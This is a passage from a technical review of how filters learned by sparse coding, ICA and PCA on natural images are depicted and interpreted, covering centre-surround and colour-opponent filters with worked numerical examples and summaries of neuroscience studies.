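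Leaving filters out has a larger effect. Huang and Zhang display 400 filters that they call typical from a set of 1,024, or 39%. For the deeper layers of their classifier, Zeiler and Fergus display a random subset, which lets readers estimate how many of the remaining filters are unreadable. A hand-picked subset doesn't allow this. For example, if 50 randomly chosen filters are all readable, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about 6% of the whole set are unreadable.

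Eichhorn and colleagues represent a 7 by 7 colour patch by 147 numbers, 49 for each of the three types of cone in the eye. To show a filter on a screen, these values must be converted to red, green and blue, and the hues in the figure depend on the conversion chosen. The picture can mislead even when the filter was learned directly from red, green and blue values. Suppose an edge filter has weights of +1 and −1 in the red channel and zero in the other two, and the figure represents zero by medium grey, (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). One side of the edge is then (1, 0.5, 0.5), a light red, and the other is (0, 0.5, 0.5), a dark blue-green. The filter appears to compare two colours, although it uses only the red channel.

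### Why competing units have no fixed encoding filter

An overcomplete dictionary has no inverse to supply the encoding filters, and other fixed weights cannot produce the sparse code. With the earlier dictionary of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), for example, the sparsest code for the patch (1, 0) uses only the first basis function and the sparsest code for (0, 1) uses only the second, so the third coefficient is zero for both. If that coefficient were a weighted sum of the pixels, it would also be zero for (1, 1), the sum of the two patches. But the sparsest code for (1, 1) uses only the third basis function, with a coefficient of 1.41.

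The reason is the competition described earlier. Olshausen and Field point out that their basis functions are also the feedforward weights, but a unit's drive has other terms that depend on which other units are active, and a picture of the unit alone can't show those terms.

Some overcomplete systems, including SAEs, have fixed encoding filters by design. Huang and Zhang trained 1,024 filters as plain weighted sums of patches reduced to 82 dimensions. In such systems, one can print the encoding filters and the basis functions side by side.

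Where no fixed filter exists, one can still measure responses. For a unit that computes a weighted sum, a single bright pixel on a zero background returns the weight at that position, and testing every position recovers the whole encoding filter. In a sparse code the result also depends on the penalty. Take the two-pixel dictionary of (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) again, and let the cost be half the squared error plus 0.3 times the summed sizes of the coefficients. The best coefficients are then:

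| Patch | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Spot on the left, (1, 0) | 0.7 | 0 |
| Spot on the right, (0, 1) | 0 | 0.5 |
| Second basis function, (0.6, 0.8) | 0 | 0.7 |

The spot map of unit 1 is (0.7, 0), which has the same shape as its basis function. The weight of −0.75 in its linear encoding filter does not show up in the map, because a negative response to a spot on the right would reduce the error by less than it adds to the penalty. Unit 2 has the spot map (0, 0.5) although its basis function covers both pixels, because unit 1 represents a spot on the left with less error and penalty combined. The maps also predict responses to other patches badly. For the patch (0.6, 0.8), adding up the responses to single spots gives 0.42 and 0.40, while the actual coefficients are 0 and 0.7.

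Olshausen and Field attribute the small differences between their model's spot maps and its basis functions mainly to the kind of selectivity that unit 2 shows. Filtering may be a second cause. They passed the spots through the same filter as the photographs, so even without competition each map would have been a filtered version of the basis function. The maps they published, for one row of the grid, do not separate the two effects.

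### Units beyond the first layer

Zeiler and Fergus observe that direct pictures of filters are mostly limited to the first layer, where the weights apply to pixels. Adding up the first-layer filters, each multiplied by a second-layer unit's weight for it, would give a correct picture of that unit if the first layer passed on its weighted sums unchanged. But their classifier first sets negative responses to zero, then keeps only the largest response in each 3 by 3 neighbourhood, and then adjusts the responses of the filters relative to one another.

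Setting negative responses to zero is enough to make a weighted sum of first-layer filters a misleading picture of a second-layer unit. If one filter is light on the left and dark on the right, another is its exact negative, and the unit gives each a weight of 1, the weighted sum is a blank grey square. But the unit responds to every vertical edge, whichever side is lighter. Keeping only the largest response in a neighbourhood causes a similar problem, because the unit then tolerates small shifts of the pattern, while the weighted sum shows it in one fixed place.

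Researchers therefore look at the images that activate a unit. The simplest method is to run many images through the network, record the unit's response at every position, and show the image patches that gave the highest responses. Zeiler and Fergus used the nine strongest activations of each unit in a validation set of 50,000 images. They also tried to find which parts of a patch mattered. They kept one strong activation, set all others in that layer to zero, and worked back towards the pixels. Along the way, they returned each value to the position where pooling had found the maximum, removed negative values, and applied the same filters in reverse.

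For one unit in the fifth layer, the nine patches seemed to have little in common, but the projections showed that the unit was responding to grass in the background. Zeiler and Fergus checked the projections by sliding a grey square across test images, and the unit's activity fell sharply when the square covered the structure in the projection. This is good evidence that the projections identify what drives the strongest responses. However, the nine patches with the strongest responses provide no information about moderate responses, which are far more common.

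The other main method constructs an image by starting from an initial one, calculating how a small change to each pixel would affect the unit's activation, changing all the pixels slightly to raise the activation, and repeating. Zeiler and Fergus credit this 2009 method to Dumitru Erhan and colleagues, but object that it needs careful initialisation and gives no information about a unit's invariances, the changes to an image that leave the unit's response the same. Later researchers measured how quickly the response falls as the image moves away from the optimum, but Zeiler and Fergus consider the invariances of higher layers too complex to approximate this way.

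For a unit in an ICA model, the two methods recover the two patterns described at the start of this section. Optimisation gives the encoding filter, because among all patches x of a given length, w·x is largest when x is proportional to w. In the two-pixel example, the optimised image is (0.8, −0.6), which gives a response of 1.25, compared with 1 for the basis function (1, 0). The patches that activate the unit strongly average to a multiple of the basis function, because the other coefficients are independent of this one and have a mean of zero. An optimised image can therefore differ from the photographs that activate a unit most strongly, even when both methods work correctly.

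### What a filter figure has to state

A figure of learned filters can count as evidence if the paper states:

- whether the squares show basis functions, encoding filters or measured responses, and whether they apply to original or preprocessed pixels;
- the preprocessing, including any conversion between colour channels and screen colours;
- the rule for contrast, the shade that stands for zero, and the sizes of the filters before rescaling;
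- how many filters the method learned, and how the authors chose and ordered the ones in the figure;
- for activating images, the collection they come from and the part of the response range they represent;
- for optimised images, the starting image and any limit on the pixel values.

Olshausen and Field meet most of these requirements in a single caption, which gives the formula of the preprocessing filter, the grey-scale rule and the number of basis functions, but not their lengths. A paper that claims a unit *responds* to the pattern in its square also needs to give the full rule that turns a patch into a response, including the cut-off or penalty.

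## Centre-surround filters

An encoding filter can have a centre-surround shape even when no basis function contains a ring and the images contain no spots, because similar brightness in neighbouring pixels is enough to produce it. But round filters also appear when researchers whiten the images before training, which removes most of that similarity, so the shape has at least two possible causes.

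### How whitening produces a ring

Atick and Redlich (1992), in *What Does the Retina Know About Natural Scenes?*, offer a reason why retinal cells have centre-surround receptive fields. Following Barlow, they argue that the retina makes its signals as statistically independent as possible, as a first step towards a less redundant representation in the cortex. In their theory, this means whitening the input as far as noise allows.

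The strength of a spatial frequency f in natural scenes falls off roughly as 1/f, so a whitening filter has to multiply it by an amount proportional to f. This rule doesn't determine the phases. The symmetric choice is to leave them unchanged, which gives a filter that looks much the same in all directions. A uniform patch has a frequency of zero, so the filter's response to it must be zero. That response is the brightness times the sum of the filter's weights, so the weights must add up to zero, and a ring of negative weights around the centre balances the positive weights in it.

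Noise changes the filter at the other end of the scale. The random arrival of photons adds noise with about the same power at every frequency, while the power of the image keeps falling, so beyond some frequency a whitening filter would mostly amplify noise. A simple way to allow for this is to multiply the whitening gain by the fraction of the power that belongs to the image:

gain = (1/√S) × S/(S + N)

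Here S is the power of the image at a given frequency and N is the power of the noise. With S = 100/f² and N = 1, the gains are:

| Frequency f | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whitening alone | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| Allowing for noise | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.24 |

The second gain peaks at a frequency of 10 and then falls, which spreads the filter's centre into a smooth spot. In dimmer light, photon noise grows relative to image contrast. With a quarter of the light, N rises to 4, the peak moves down to a frequency of 5, and the whole filter becomes twice as wide.

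Atick and Redlich derived filters that also depend on the average brightness, and compared the resulting contrast sensitivity curves with measurements of human vision. At low frequencies, their theory predicts approximately Weber's law, under which the contrast someone needs to see a pattern is the same at every light level. At high frequencies, it predicts the De Vries-Rose law, under which the required contrast is inversely proportional to the square root of the light level. These predictions can provide a stricter test of the theory than the filter's shape, because any symmetric filter that does not respond to uniform brightness has a centre and an opposed surround, whatever its purpose.

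Real retinas only partly whiten their input. In *Do retinal ganglion cells project natural scenes to their principal subspace*, Abbasi-Asl, Pehlevan and colleagues (2016) recorded the responses of 152 salamander ganglion cells, the output cells of the retina, to natural movies. The firing rates were less correlated than the scenes, but significant correlations remained. This rules out complete whitening, but not Atick and Redlich's version, in which noise limits how much the retina whitens.

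Graham, Chandler and Field (2006), in *Can the theory of “whitening” explain the center-surround properties*, object that a flattened response spectrum can mean either that the responses of different cells are uncorrelated or that all cells are about equally active when the animal looks at natural scenes. They conclude that explaining the known linear properties of retinal coding requires at least three constraints: decorrelation, equal activity, and a limit on the size or number of connections.

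### A ring with no spot in the data

A single row of pixels can show that the ring does not depend on spots in the images. In this example, every pixel has a variance of 1 and pixels k steps apart have a correlation of 0.9ᵏ, so neighbours correlate at 0.9 and pixels two steps apart at 0.81. A computer can generate such rows by setting each pixel to 0.9 times its left neighbour plus a new, independent random number. This procedure contains no spots or rings, and it is not symmetric between left and right.

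The inverse of the covariance matrix C is nevertheless full of them. Away from the ends, each of its rows has only three nonzero entries:

(−0.9, 1 + 0.9², −0.9) / (1 − 0.9²) ≈ (−4.7, 9.5, −4.7)

Used as a filter, this row computes the difference between the middle pixel and its best linear prediction based on the neighbouring pixels (about half of their sum), then multiplies that difference by 9.5. The output is 9.5 when the middle pixel has brightness 1 and all the others have brightness 0, but only about 0.05 when every pixel has brightness 1.

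The symmetric whitening filter is a row of C^(−1/2). It sharpens less than the C⁻¹ filter, because applying it twice has the same effect as applying C⁻¹ once. Its five middle weights are about (−0.18, −0.91, 2.79, −0.91, −0.18), and the weights further out are negative and smaller in magnitude. Both filters are one-dimensional versions of the centre-surround pattern. But the image content that accompanies the C⁻¹ filter's response is C times the filter, which is one bright pixel with no ring.

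### Overlapping blobs

Shan, Tong and Cottrell (2016), in *A Single Model Explains both Visual and Auditory Precortical Coding*, built a model of the retina that shows the same difference on photographs. They started from PCA, which compresses patches with the smallest possible squared error but connects every unit to every pixel and gives a few units most of the variance. Their variant, a form of sparse PCA, minimises

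½⟨‖x − As‖²⟩ + λ Σ|Aₖᵢ|

while keeping the mean square of each coefficient in s at 1 or less. The penalty applies to the basis functions in A. It therefore limits the number of connections, whereas the penalty in sparse coding limits the coefficients.

Shan and colleagues learned 100 basis functions from 20 by 20 pixel patches, with 96.31% of the weights exactly zero. Each unit connects to about 15 of the 400 pixels on average, but together the units capture 99.23% of the variance that 100 principal components capture. The basis functions are round blobs that tile the patch. The encoding filters, which are the rows of W = (AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀ, each have a centre and an opposing surround.

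Four pixels and three blobs show where the surround comes from. Let the basis functions be

- φ₁ = (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0)
- φ₂ = (0, 0.71, 0.71, 0)
- φ₃ = (0, 0, 0.71, 0.71)

Each blob has length 1 and overlaps its neighbour by 0.5. Multiplying the patch by φ₂ alone would therefore give the coefficient of φ₂ plus half of the coefficients of φ₁ and φ₃. The encoding filter 2φ₂ − φ₁ − φ₃, or (−0.71, 0.71, 0.71, −0.71), removes these extra contributions. Shan and colleagues explain that with more blobs, subtracting the neighbours removes slightly too much, so the filter adds back a little of the blobs beyond them, and so on outwards with quickly shrinking weights.

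Shan and colleagues then repeated the training on two kinds of noise. White noise, in which the pixels are unrelated, gave basis functions and filters of one pixel each, so the method doesn't produce centre-surround filters from just any data. Pink noise, which has the 1/f spectrum of natural scenes but no objects or edges, gave essentially the same blobs and centre-surround filters as the photographs. This is to be expected because, by their own analysis, the reconstruction error depends only on the correlations between pairs of pixels when λ is small and there are fewer units than pixels. The model therefore cannot distinguish a photograph from noise with the same correlations, and its centre-surround filters cannot be evidence of anything in the scenes beyond those correlations.

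The model also does not explain why the retina has separate cells for light and dark spots. The sign of each basis function is arbitrary, so a filter with a light centre and its negative are equally good solutions.

### Round filters from whitened photographs

Neighbouring pixels in whitened photographs are only weakly correlated, so a unit trained on them has little shared brightness to subtract. Several sparse models still learn round patterns from these images. The patterns can be plain blobs in whitened space, but their encoding filters become sharper and gain a surrounding ring when translated back to the original pixels. The lack of orientation in some learned patterns needs explaining, because nearly all the sparse coding and ICA filters described so far are edges and bars.

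Rehn and Sommer (2007), in *A network that uses few active neurones to code visual input*, traced this to the penalty. Olshausen and Field's logarithmic penalty, which leaves many coefficients tiny but not zero, imposes what Rehn and Sommer call soft sparseness. They compared it with hard sparseness, a penalty of θ for every active unit regardless of the size of its coefficient:

cost = ½‖x − Σ aᵢφᵢ‖² + θ × (number of active units)

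If all basis functions have length 1, a unit with coefficient a lowers the error term by at most a²/2, so using it is worthwhile only if |a| is greater than √(2θ). For patches of 16 by 16 pixels, θ was 0.31, giving a threshold of about 0.79, and the measured coefficients had a gap of about that size on either side of zero. In a reconstruction from patches of 8 by 8 pixels, an average of 4.8 of the 192 units were active.

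Rehn and Sommer applied both penalties to whitened patches, with three times as many units as input dimensions. The soft penalty gave edge filters but no blobs, while the hard penalty gave edges, unoriented blobs, and filters with many parallel stripes. They attribute the variety to the small number of active units, because each basis function then learns from a small, tightly selected sample of patches.

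For each penalty, the researchers chose the strength that made the filters most similar to receptive fields from monkey V1. This selection partly explains why the hard penalty's filters match V1 so closely. The difference between the two penalties is better evidence, since the soft penalty's strength was chosen the same way and it still produced no blobs.

Zylberberg, Murphy and DeWeese (2011), in *A sparse coding model with synaptically local plasticity and spiking neurons*, obtained round filters from a network closer to biology. Its 1,536 units communicate by spikes, brief all-or-nothing pulses, and receive 16 by 16 patches of the whitened photographs that Olshausen and Field had used. After each patch, the network changes three sets of numbers:

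- inhibition between units i and m: ΔWᵢₘ = α(nᵢnₘ − p²)
- weight from pixel k to unit i: ΔQᵢₖ = βnᵢ(xₖ − nᵢQᵢₖ)
- firing threshold of unit i: Δθᵢ = γ(nᵢ − p)

Here nᵢ is the number of spikes from unit i, and p is the target average, 0.05 spikes per patch. The first rule strengthens inhibition between units that fire together more often than they would by chance. The third raises the threshold of a unit that fires too often.

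All three rules are local, meaning that each connection changes based only on its own strength and the activity at its two ends. By contrast, Olshausen and Field's update adds part of the residual to each basis function, and the residual depends on every other active unit. Zylberberg and colleagues show that the second rule approximates this update on average when the units are sparse and uncorrelated. The term it omits, p² times the sum of the other units' weights, is small because p² is only 0.0025 when p is 0.05, and because positive and negative weights at the same pixel largely cancel.

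The network learned small unoriented filters, Gabor-like filters and long edge detectors. Zylberberg and colleagues report that the whole network fires an average of 75 spikes per patch, so its code is much less sparse than the one with 4.8 active units, although its patches are four times as large. In both models, no unit can make an arbitrarily small contribution, because a spiking unit contributes a whole number of spikes and a unit under the hard penalty contributes either nothing or more than the threshold.

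### Adding parts or hiding them

Bornschein, Henniges and Lücke (2013), in *Are V1 Simple Cells Optimized for Visual Occlusions?*, offer an explanation that includes this restriction. They compared three models on the same photographs, preprocessed with a centre-surround filter. One was standard sparse coding, with continuous coefficients. In the other two, every basis function is either present at full strength or absent. One of these two models adds up the basis functions that are present. The other takes, at each pixel, the value with the largest magnitude among them, to roughly imitate objects that hide one another.

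A crossing of two bars shows why the rule for combining patterns affects which patterns a model has to learn. Let one basis function be a 3 by 3 vertical bar with columns of −0.5, 1 and −0.5, and let the other be the same bar turned on its side. Together they produce:

| Rule | Centre pixel | Four side pixels | Four corner pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, each coefficient 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | −0.5 |
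| Addition, each coefficient 1 | 2 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Largest magnitude | 1 | 1 | −0.5 |

With continuous coefficients, the two bars add up to a fairly round spot of ordinary strength, so the dictionary doesn't need a separate basis function for spots. If the coefficients can only be 0 or 1, the spot is twice as strong as typical spots in the patches. Under the largest-magnitude rule, the bars form a cross, so the model can represent a spot only if it has a basis function for one.

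The same bars help to explain Rehn and Sommer's result. A dictionary with basis functions of length 1 needs two coefficients of about 1.06 to make the weaker spot out of bars, or one coefficient of 1.5 if it contains the spot itself. Including the spot lowers the summed size of the coefficients by 29% but halves the number of active units. A penalty on the number of active units therefore favours including more spots in a dictionary of limited size.

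The three models differed as this argument predicts. Standard sparse coding had the lowest share of what Bornschein and colleagues call "globular" filters, which are round filters that a centre-surround function fits better than a Gabor function does. The additive model with all-or-nothing coefficients had a higher share. The largest-magnitude model had by far the highest, and its share depended little on the number of units. Recordings from macaques, ferrets and mice tended to have somewhat lower shares than the largest-magnitude model and far higher shares than both additive models.

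The largest-magnitude model was also sparser. In one comparison, it used four to five basis functions per patch, while the additive all-or-nothing model used seven to eight. To test whether this explained its round filters, Bornschein and colleagues repeated the comparison with sparseness fixed at the same level in both models, and the largest-magnitude model still had many more round filters. It also had more when they replaced the centre-surround preprocessing with symmetric whitening, although its share of them fell.

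This is good evidence that the combination rule matters, but weaker evidence that V1 is adapted to occlusion. In a real scene the nearer object hides the other one, whether or not it has the greater contrast, so the largest-magnitude rule only approximates occlusion. Rehn and Sommer also obtained round filters with plain addition. Bornschein and colleagues reply that earlier additive models with many round filters used a sparseness level set by hand, whereas their own model estimated it from the images.

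The largest-magnitude model was also the worst of the three at reconstruction. On four example patches, its normalised error ranged from 0.42 to 0.63, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 for the additive all-or-nothing model and 0.08 to 0.12 for standard sparse coding. Its advantage in these examples was that its basis functions usually lined up with visible parts of the patch. Its globular basis functions tended to represent corners and the ends of branches, so even in this model they did not necessarily represent round shapes.

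### Round filters without a sparseness penalty

*Emergence of sparse coding, balance and decorrelation* (Ruslim, Spencer and colleagues, 2025) trained a more detailed spiking model of V1, with 400 excitatory and 100 inhibitory units. Connections change according to the relative timing of spikes, and each unit adjusts its threshold to approach a target firing rate. The model has no cost function. Its input comes from 512 simulated cells of the lateral geniculate nucleus, the relay between retina and cortex. Half of these cells respond when a point is brighter than its surroundings, and half when it is darker.

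Ruslim and colleagues trained their model on 120,000 presentations of 16 by 16 patches, then mapped its receptive fields with 100,000 white-noise images. They found Gabor-like fields and unoriented blobs. A Gabor function fitted 369 of the 400 excitatory units with an error below 10%. Ruslim and colleagues suggest that the other 31 may be blobs or units in transition between two receptive fields. Some of the 369 may also be round, because a Gabor function with a short envelope and less than one full stripe looks like a blob and can fit one well, so 31 is not a count of the round fields.

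Ruslim and colleagues emphasise that nothing in the model explicitly imposes sparseness, but the target firing rate has much the same effect. Excitatory units have a target of 2 spikes per second, or 0.8 per 400-millisecond patch. When they raised the target, responses became less sparse and receptive fields more similar. The model also cannot explain where centre-surround receptive fields come from, because a centre-surround filter processes every image before the network receives it. A V1 unit driven by a single input cell would have a centre-surround receptive field without having learned anything about spots.

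### Which test separates the explanations

Someone who finds a centre-surround unit in a learned dictionary can test four explanations by changing one part of the training at a time:

| Possible source of the round filter | Change | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Correlations between pairs of pixels | Train on noise with the same spectrum as the photographs | The filter still appears |
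| The sparseness assumption | Change the penalty but keep the images and the combination rule | The share of round filters changes |
| The way parts combine | Replace addition with occlusion at the same level of sparseness | The share of round filters changes |
| Spots in the scenes | Train on artificial scenes with and without spots | Round filters appear only when there are spots |

The noise control should come first because it is easy to run and can rule out the most interesting interpretations. If training on noise also produces the filter, the filter is not evidence of objects, parts or spots. For a model trained on whitened images, the noise should be whitened in the same way. Its distribution is then the same in every direction, apart from correlations that the whitening filter leaves behind, so nothing else in it favours round patterns. Round filters that appear for whitened photographs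 but not for whitened noise must depend on more than pairwise correlations.

In the second test, a stricter sparseness constraint can either produce blobs or remove them. Rehn and Sommer got blobs by making sparseness stricter, while Hoyer's experiments with non-negative factorisation produced blobs without a sparseness constraint and edges when he added one. A blob can therefore come from a very sparse code or from one that is hardly sparse, and the only way to tell which is to train on the same images with a series of penalties.

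Nobody can change the training of cells in V1, so Bornschein and colleagues propose measuring how cells at the same location respond to two single edges and to their crossing. The responses to the crossing should differ more from the responses to the single edges if parts add together than if one part hides the other.

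## Colour-opponent filters

A centre-surround filter subtracts the brightness of neighbouring pixels because neighbouring pixels have similar values. Similarly, a colour-opponent filter subtracts one colour channel from another because the channels of a single pixel have similar values. Almost any colour images produce such filters, so opponency alone is weak evidence of what the images contain. The colours a filter opposes and their arrangement in the patch are better evidence, but they also depend on the sensor, the preprocessing and sometimes the lens.

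### From correlated channels to opponent ones

Human colour vision starts with three types of cone, retinal cells that respond mainly to long (L), middle (M) or short (S) wavelengths. Their sensitivities overlap, especially those of L and M, so light that excites one type usually excites the others. The red, green and blue channels of a camera image are correlated for similar reasons.

Two channels are enough to show the consequence. Suppose that r and g each have a mean of zero and a variance of 1, and that their correlation is 0.9. Then

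variance of (r + g)/√2 = (1 + 1 + 2 × 0.9)/2 = 1.9

variance of (r − g)/√2 = (1 + 1 − 2 × 0.9)/2 = 0.1

The sum and the difference are uncorrelated, because their covariance is half the difference between the two variances, which are equal. PCA therefore returns these two directions, one light-dark and one opponent. The calculation uses no information about objects, edges or lighting, and any positive correlation gives the same two directions.

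The argument extends to three channels. When all three are positively correlated, the weights of the first component all have the same sign. Every later component is at right angles to the first, so the products of its weights with those of the first must add up to zero, which requires weights of both signs. This is why Lee, Wachtler and Sejnowski (2002), in *Color opponency is an efficient representation of spectral properties in natural scenes*, describe opponency as an inevitable result of PCA on colour signals.

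The sensors determine which colours are opposed. The table compares two sets of made-up correlations. All variances are 1, and the weights are listed in the order long (L), middle (M), short (S). In the first row, L and M correlate at 0.99 and S correlates with both at 0.8, which roughly imitates human cones. In the second, the sensors are evenly spaced, with a correlation of 0.9 between neighbours and 0.8 between the outer two.

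| Sensors | Light-dark | First opponent direction | Second opponent direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cone-like | (0.59, 0.59, 0.55), variance 2.73 | (0.39, 0.39, −0.84), variance 0.26 | (0.71, −0.71, 0), variance 0.01 |
| Evenly spaced | (0.57, 0.59, 0.57), variance 2.73 | (0.71, 0, −0.71), variance 0.20 | (0.42, −0.81, 0.42), variance 0.07 |

The cone-like sensors give yellow against blue and red against green. The evenly spaced ones give red against blue and magenta against green.

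Opponency also depends on whether the picture shows the basis function or the encoding filter. If we whiten the two-channel example symmetrically, the first unit's encoding filter is (1.94, −1.22), which is red minus green, but its basis function is (0.85, 0.53), which adds both colours. Lee and colleagues consider the difference between filters and basis functions small for grey images but not negligible for colour, and they interpret the basis functions.

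### Principal components of natural colours

Gershon Buchsbaum and Allan Gottschalk published the classic derivation of opponent channels in 1983. Ruderman, Cronin and Chiao (1998) report in *Statistics of cone responses to natural images* that Buchsbaum and Gottschalk used model stimuli and showed that, under certain conditions, an orthogonal transformation decorrelates the cone signals into a luminance-like channel, a blue-yellow channel and a red-green channel. Hernández-Cámara, Daudén-Oliver and colleagues (2024) write in *Alignment of color discrimination in humans and image segmentation networks* that the pair analysed colours from natural images. But Ruderman and colleagues say their own work differs from the 1983 derivation in using real images.

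They photographed 12 scenes, most of them full of foliage, around Baltimore and Brisbane with a hyperspectral camera, which records the light in many narrow wavelength bands. From the measured reflectances and a standard daylight spectrum, they calculated the L, M and S responses at 196,608 pixels. They then took logarithms and ran PCA, which gave three axes very close to these:

- (L + M + S)/√3, with a standard deviation of 0.353
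- (L + M − 2S)/√6, with a standard deviation of 0.0732
- (L − M)/√2, with a standard deviation of 0.00745

The first axis has equal weights because a change in light level multiplies all three responses by the same factor, which adds the same amount to each logarithm. This axis accounts for about 96% of the variance, the yellow-blue axis for about 4% and the red-green axis for only 0.04%. A program that minimises squared error could leave out the red-green axis almost entirely, although people easily tell red from green. A colour filter's contribution to reconstruction is therefore a poor guide to its importance to a viewer.

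Ruderman and colleagues also ran PCA on 3 by 3 pixel patches. Each of the 27 components varied along only one of the three colour axes, so none contained orange or purple. The axes separated less cleanly in larger patches. Wachtler, Lee and Sejnowski (2001), in *Chromatic structure of natural scenes*, analysed 7 by 7 patches from other scenes and found some components with intermediate colours. They took this as a sign that the two chromatic directions were somewhat correlated.

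### Edges between colours

ICA adds localised edges and does not require colour directions to be at right angles. Patrik Hoyer and Aapo Hyvärinen applied it to colour photographs in 2000. In the same year, Tailor, Finkel and Buchsbaum published results from JPEG-compressed images. According to Wachtler and colleagues, the filters from these images included achromatic filters and chromatic filters mainly along two colour directions. Lee and colleagues found Hoyer and Hyvärinen's results qualitatively similar to their own, but could not compare the exact colour axes because calibration data for those photographs were unavailable.

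Wachtler and colleagues avoided that problem by starting from hyperspectral images of eight outdoor scenes around Bristol, with 31 wavebands per pixel. They converted each pixel to the logarithms of its three cone responses and cut out 7 by 7 patches, which gave 147 numbers per patch and 147 basis functions. Some were uniform in colour, and others were light-dark edges like those from grey photographs. Most of the chromatic functions were opponent, meaning their pixels' colours lay roughly along a line through the neutral point. Most of the opponent functions were also oriented, so they represent edges between colours.

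Many of the chromatic functions with large contributions run from light blue to dark yellow, so calling them "blue-yellow" leaves out their change in brightness. Others run from blue to orange or from bluish green to orange. None opposes L to M alone, as the third principal component does. Wachtler and colleagues attribute these mixed directions to the negative correlation between L − M and S signals in natural images. They suspect that PCA misses them because its components have to be at right angles.

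Two of the uniform functions, one green and one purple, were near mirror images. In one photograph, the green function contributed strongly in the trees and weakly in the sky and on a grey reference card. This single example is modest evidence that the function tracks foliage, though dark areas also activated it.

The ICA algorithm in this study assumed sparse coefficients. Lee and colleagues repeated the analysis on the same eight scenes with an algorithm that instead estimates the shape of each coefficient's distribution from the data. They got the same three kinds of basis function, and the coefficients were still very sparse, with an average kurtosis of 18.6, compared with 6.6 for PCA. Only the coefficient of a uniform green function was not sparse. It was active almost all the time, probably because these scenes contain a lot of green.

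Learned colour filters resemble cortical cells less closely than grey edge filters do. Researchers have often linked colour coding in the cortex to double-opponent cells, whose classical receptive field is round, with opposite colour preferences in the centre and the surround. Lee and colleagues point out that their chromatic functions are not round, and that the regions where different cone types contribute do not line up. They note that physiologists have also found oriented, colour-selective cells in V1.

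All these studies gave every pixel three colour values, whereas a retina has only one cone at each location. Doi, Inui and colleagues (2003) simulated this cone mosaic, removed the pairwise correlations, and then applied ICA. The filters from the first step already resembled certain cells in the relay between retina and cortex, in both spatial layout and colour. Colour opponency therefore doesn't require ICA, and Eichhorn and colleagues also found it in both their PCA and ICA filters. *Spatio-Chromatic Adaptation via Higher-Order Canonical Correlation Analysis of Natural Images* describes opponency as a consistent result across image types and across methods with and without higher-order statistics. ICA contributes the small oriented edges and the tilted colour axes.

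### Sensors or scenes

Two cone types can be correlated because their sensitivities overlap or because natural light has similar strength at neighbouring wavelengths. Lee and colleagues separated these causes by replacing the human cones with imaginary sensors that share no wavelengths, covering 420–480, 490–550 and 560–620 nanometres. They then calculated the correlation between the long-wavelength and middle-wavelength signals, both for the natural spectra and for random spectra with no relation between wavelengths:

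| | Natural spectra | Random spectra |
|---|---|---|
| Human cones | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| Sensors without overlap | 0.94 | 0 |

Either cause alone produces a correlation above 0.9. By the two-channel calculation, the standard deviation of the sum is then more than four times that of the difference. The correlation disappears only when both causes are absent, and the pairwise reason for opponency disappears with it.

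When Lee and colleagues ran ICA on the separated sensors' responses to natural scenes, the basis functions were still strongly opponent. They remained opponent with sensors only 30 nanometres wide, even when these were spaced further apart than the human cones. Opponency was weaker at widths of 20 and 10 nanometres, and they attributed this to measurement noise. Removing the overlap also moved the red-green axis slightly towards pure L against M.

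This experiment is good evidence that scenes contribute to opponency. But it also means an opponent filter learned from ordinary photographs could have come from the camera's overlapping channels alone. Determining whether the scenes also contributed would require varying the scenes or the sensors, as Lee and colleagues did.

*Colors of the Sublunar* proposes a physical reason why natural spectra contribute to colour opponency. It divides the spectrum into three bins and describes its shape by a slope, the difference between the two end bins, and a curvature, the difference between the middle bin and the two ends. The slope should vary more than the curvature, and the two should be uncorrelated. They are the two opponent directions of the evenly spaced sensors in the earlier table, (0.71, 0, −0.71) and (0.42, −0.81, 0.42). Smooth spectra are enough to produce these directions, whatever objects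 the light comes from.

### How preprocessing changes the palette

The colour directions in a learned dictionary also depend on what happens to the images before training. Kellner and Wachtler (2013), in *A distributed code for color in natural scenes*, used the same eight Bristol scenes but first passed the cone signals through a simplified retina with three steps:

1. From each cone signal, they subtracted a surround averaged over all three cone types and the eight neighbouring pixels. The four nearest neighbours had weights of −0.15 and the four corners −0.1, which together balance the central weight of 1.
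2. They split each result into an ON channel for positive values and an OFF channel for negative ones.
3. They compressed each channel with a logarithm.

A 7 by 7 patch has 49 pixels, and every pixel has two channels for each of three cone types, which makes 294 numbers per patch. ICA learned 294 basis functions from such patches.

The first step makes the input colour-opponent before any learning. Its filter removes uniform brightness but keeps uniform colour. On a uniform grey patch with L = M = S = 1, centre and surround cancel and all three outputs are zero. On a uniform yellow patch with L = M = 1 and S = 0, the surround is 2/3, so the outputs are 1/3, 1/3 and −2/3.

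Because the ON and OFF split is not linear, Kellner and Wachtler could not use a matrix to convert the basis functions back to cone signals. Instead, they averaged the original patches, weighting each by the unit's coefficient after discarding the 95% of coefficients nearest the peak of the distribution. In ordinary ICA, this kind of weighted average recovers the basis function. When they tested this on unfiltered cone signals, the averages looked almost identical to the basis functions but slightly less saturated.

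By eye, nearly all of the 294 pictures fell into three categories:

- uniform patches of a single colour, which made large contributions to the data;
- colour-opponent edges, localised and oriented;
- achromatic edges, with medium to small contributions.

In the earlier studies, many of the functions that contributed most were achromatic. The ranking probably changed because the first filtering step removes the broad brightness variation that dominates natural scenes.

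Kellner and Wachtler measured the colour direction of each picture by running PCA on the colours of its 49 pixels. They then scored how far the whole set of directions departed from an even spread, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfectly even distribution:

| Preprocessing | Divergence from an even spread |
|---|---|
| Symmetric whitening across space and colour | 32.11 |
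| None | 25.58 |
| Retina model, four other types of surround | 16.81 to 21.27 |
| Retina model, surround averaged over all cones | 16.65 |

The retina model spread the directions around colour space, but they still clustered near two axes, light blue to dark yellow and orange to teal. About 14% of the pictures lay on the blue-yellow axis, close to the line along which daylight changes colour. When Kellner and Wachtler took only the strongest pixel of each picture, the retina model's score fell to 2.59, compared with 21.7 without filtering. So the size of the effect depends heavily on how one measures a filter's colour.

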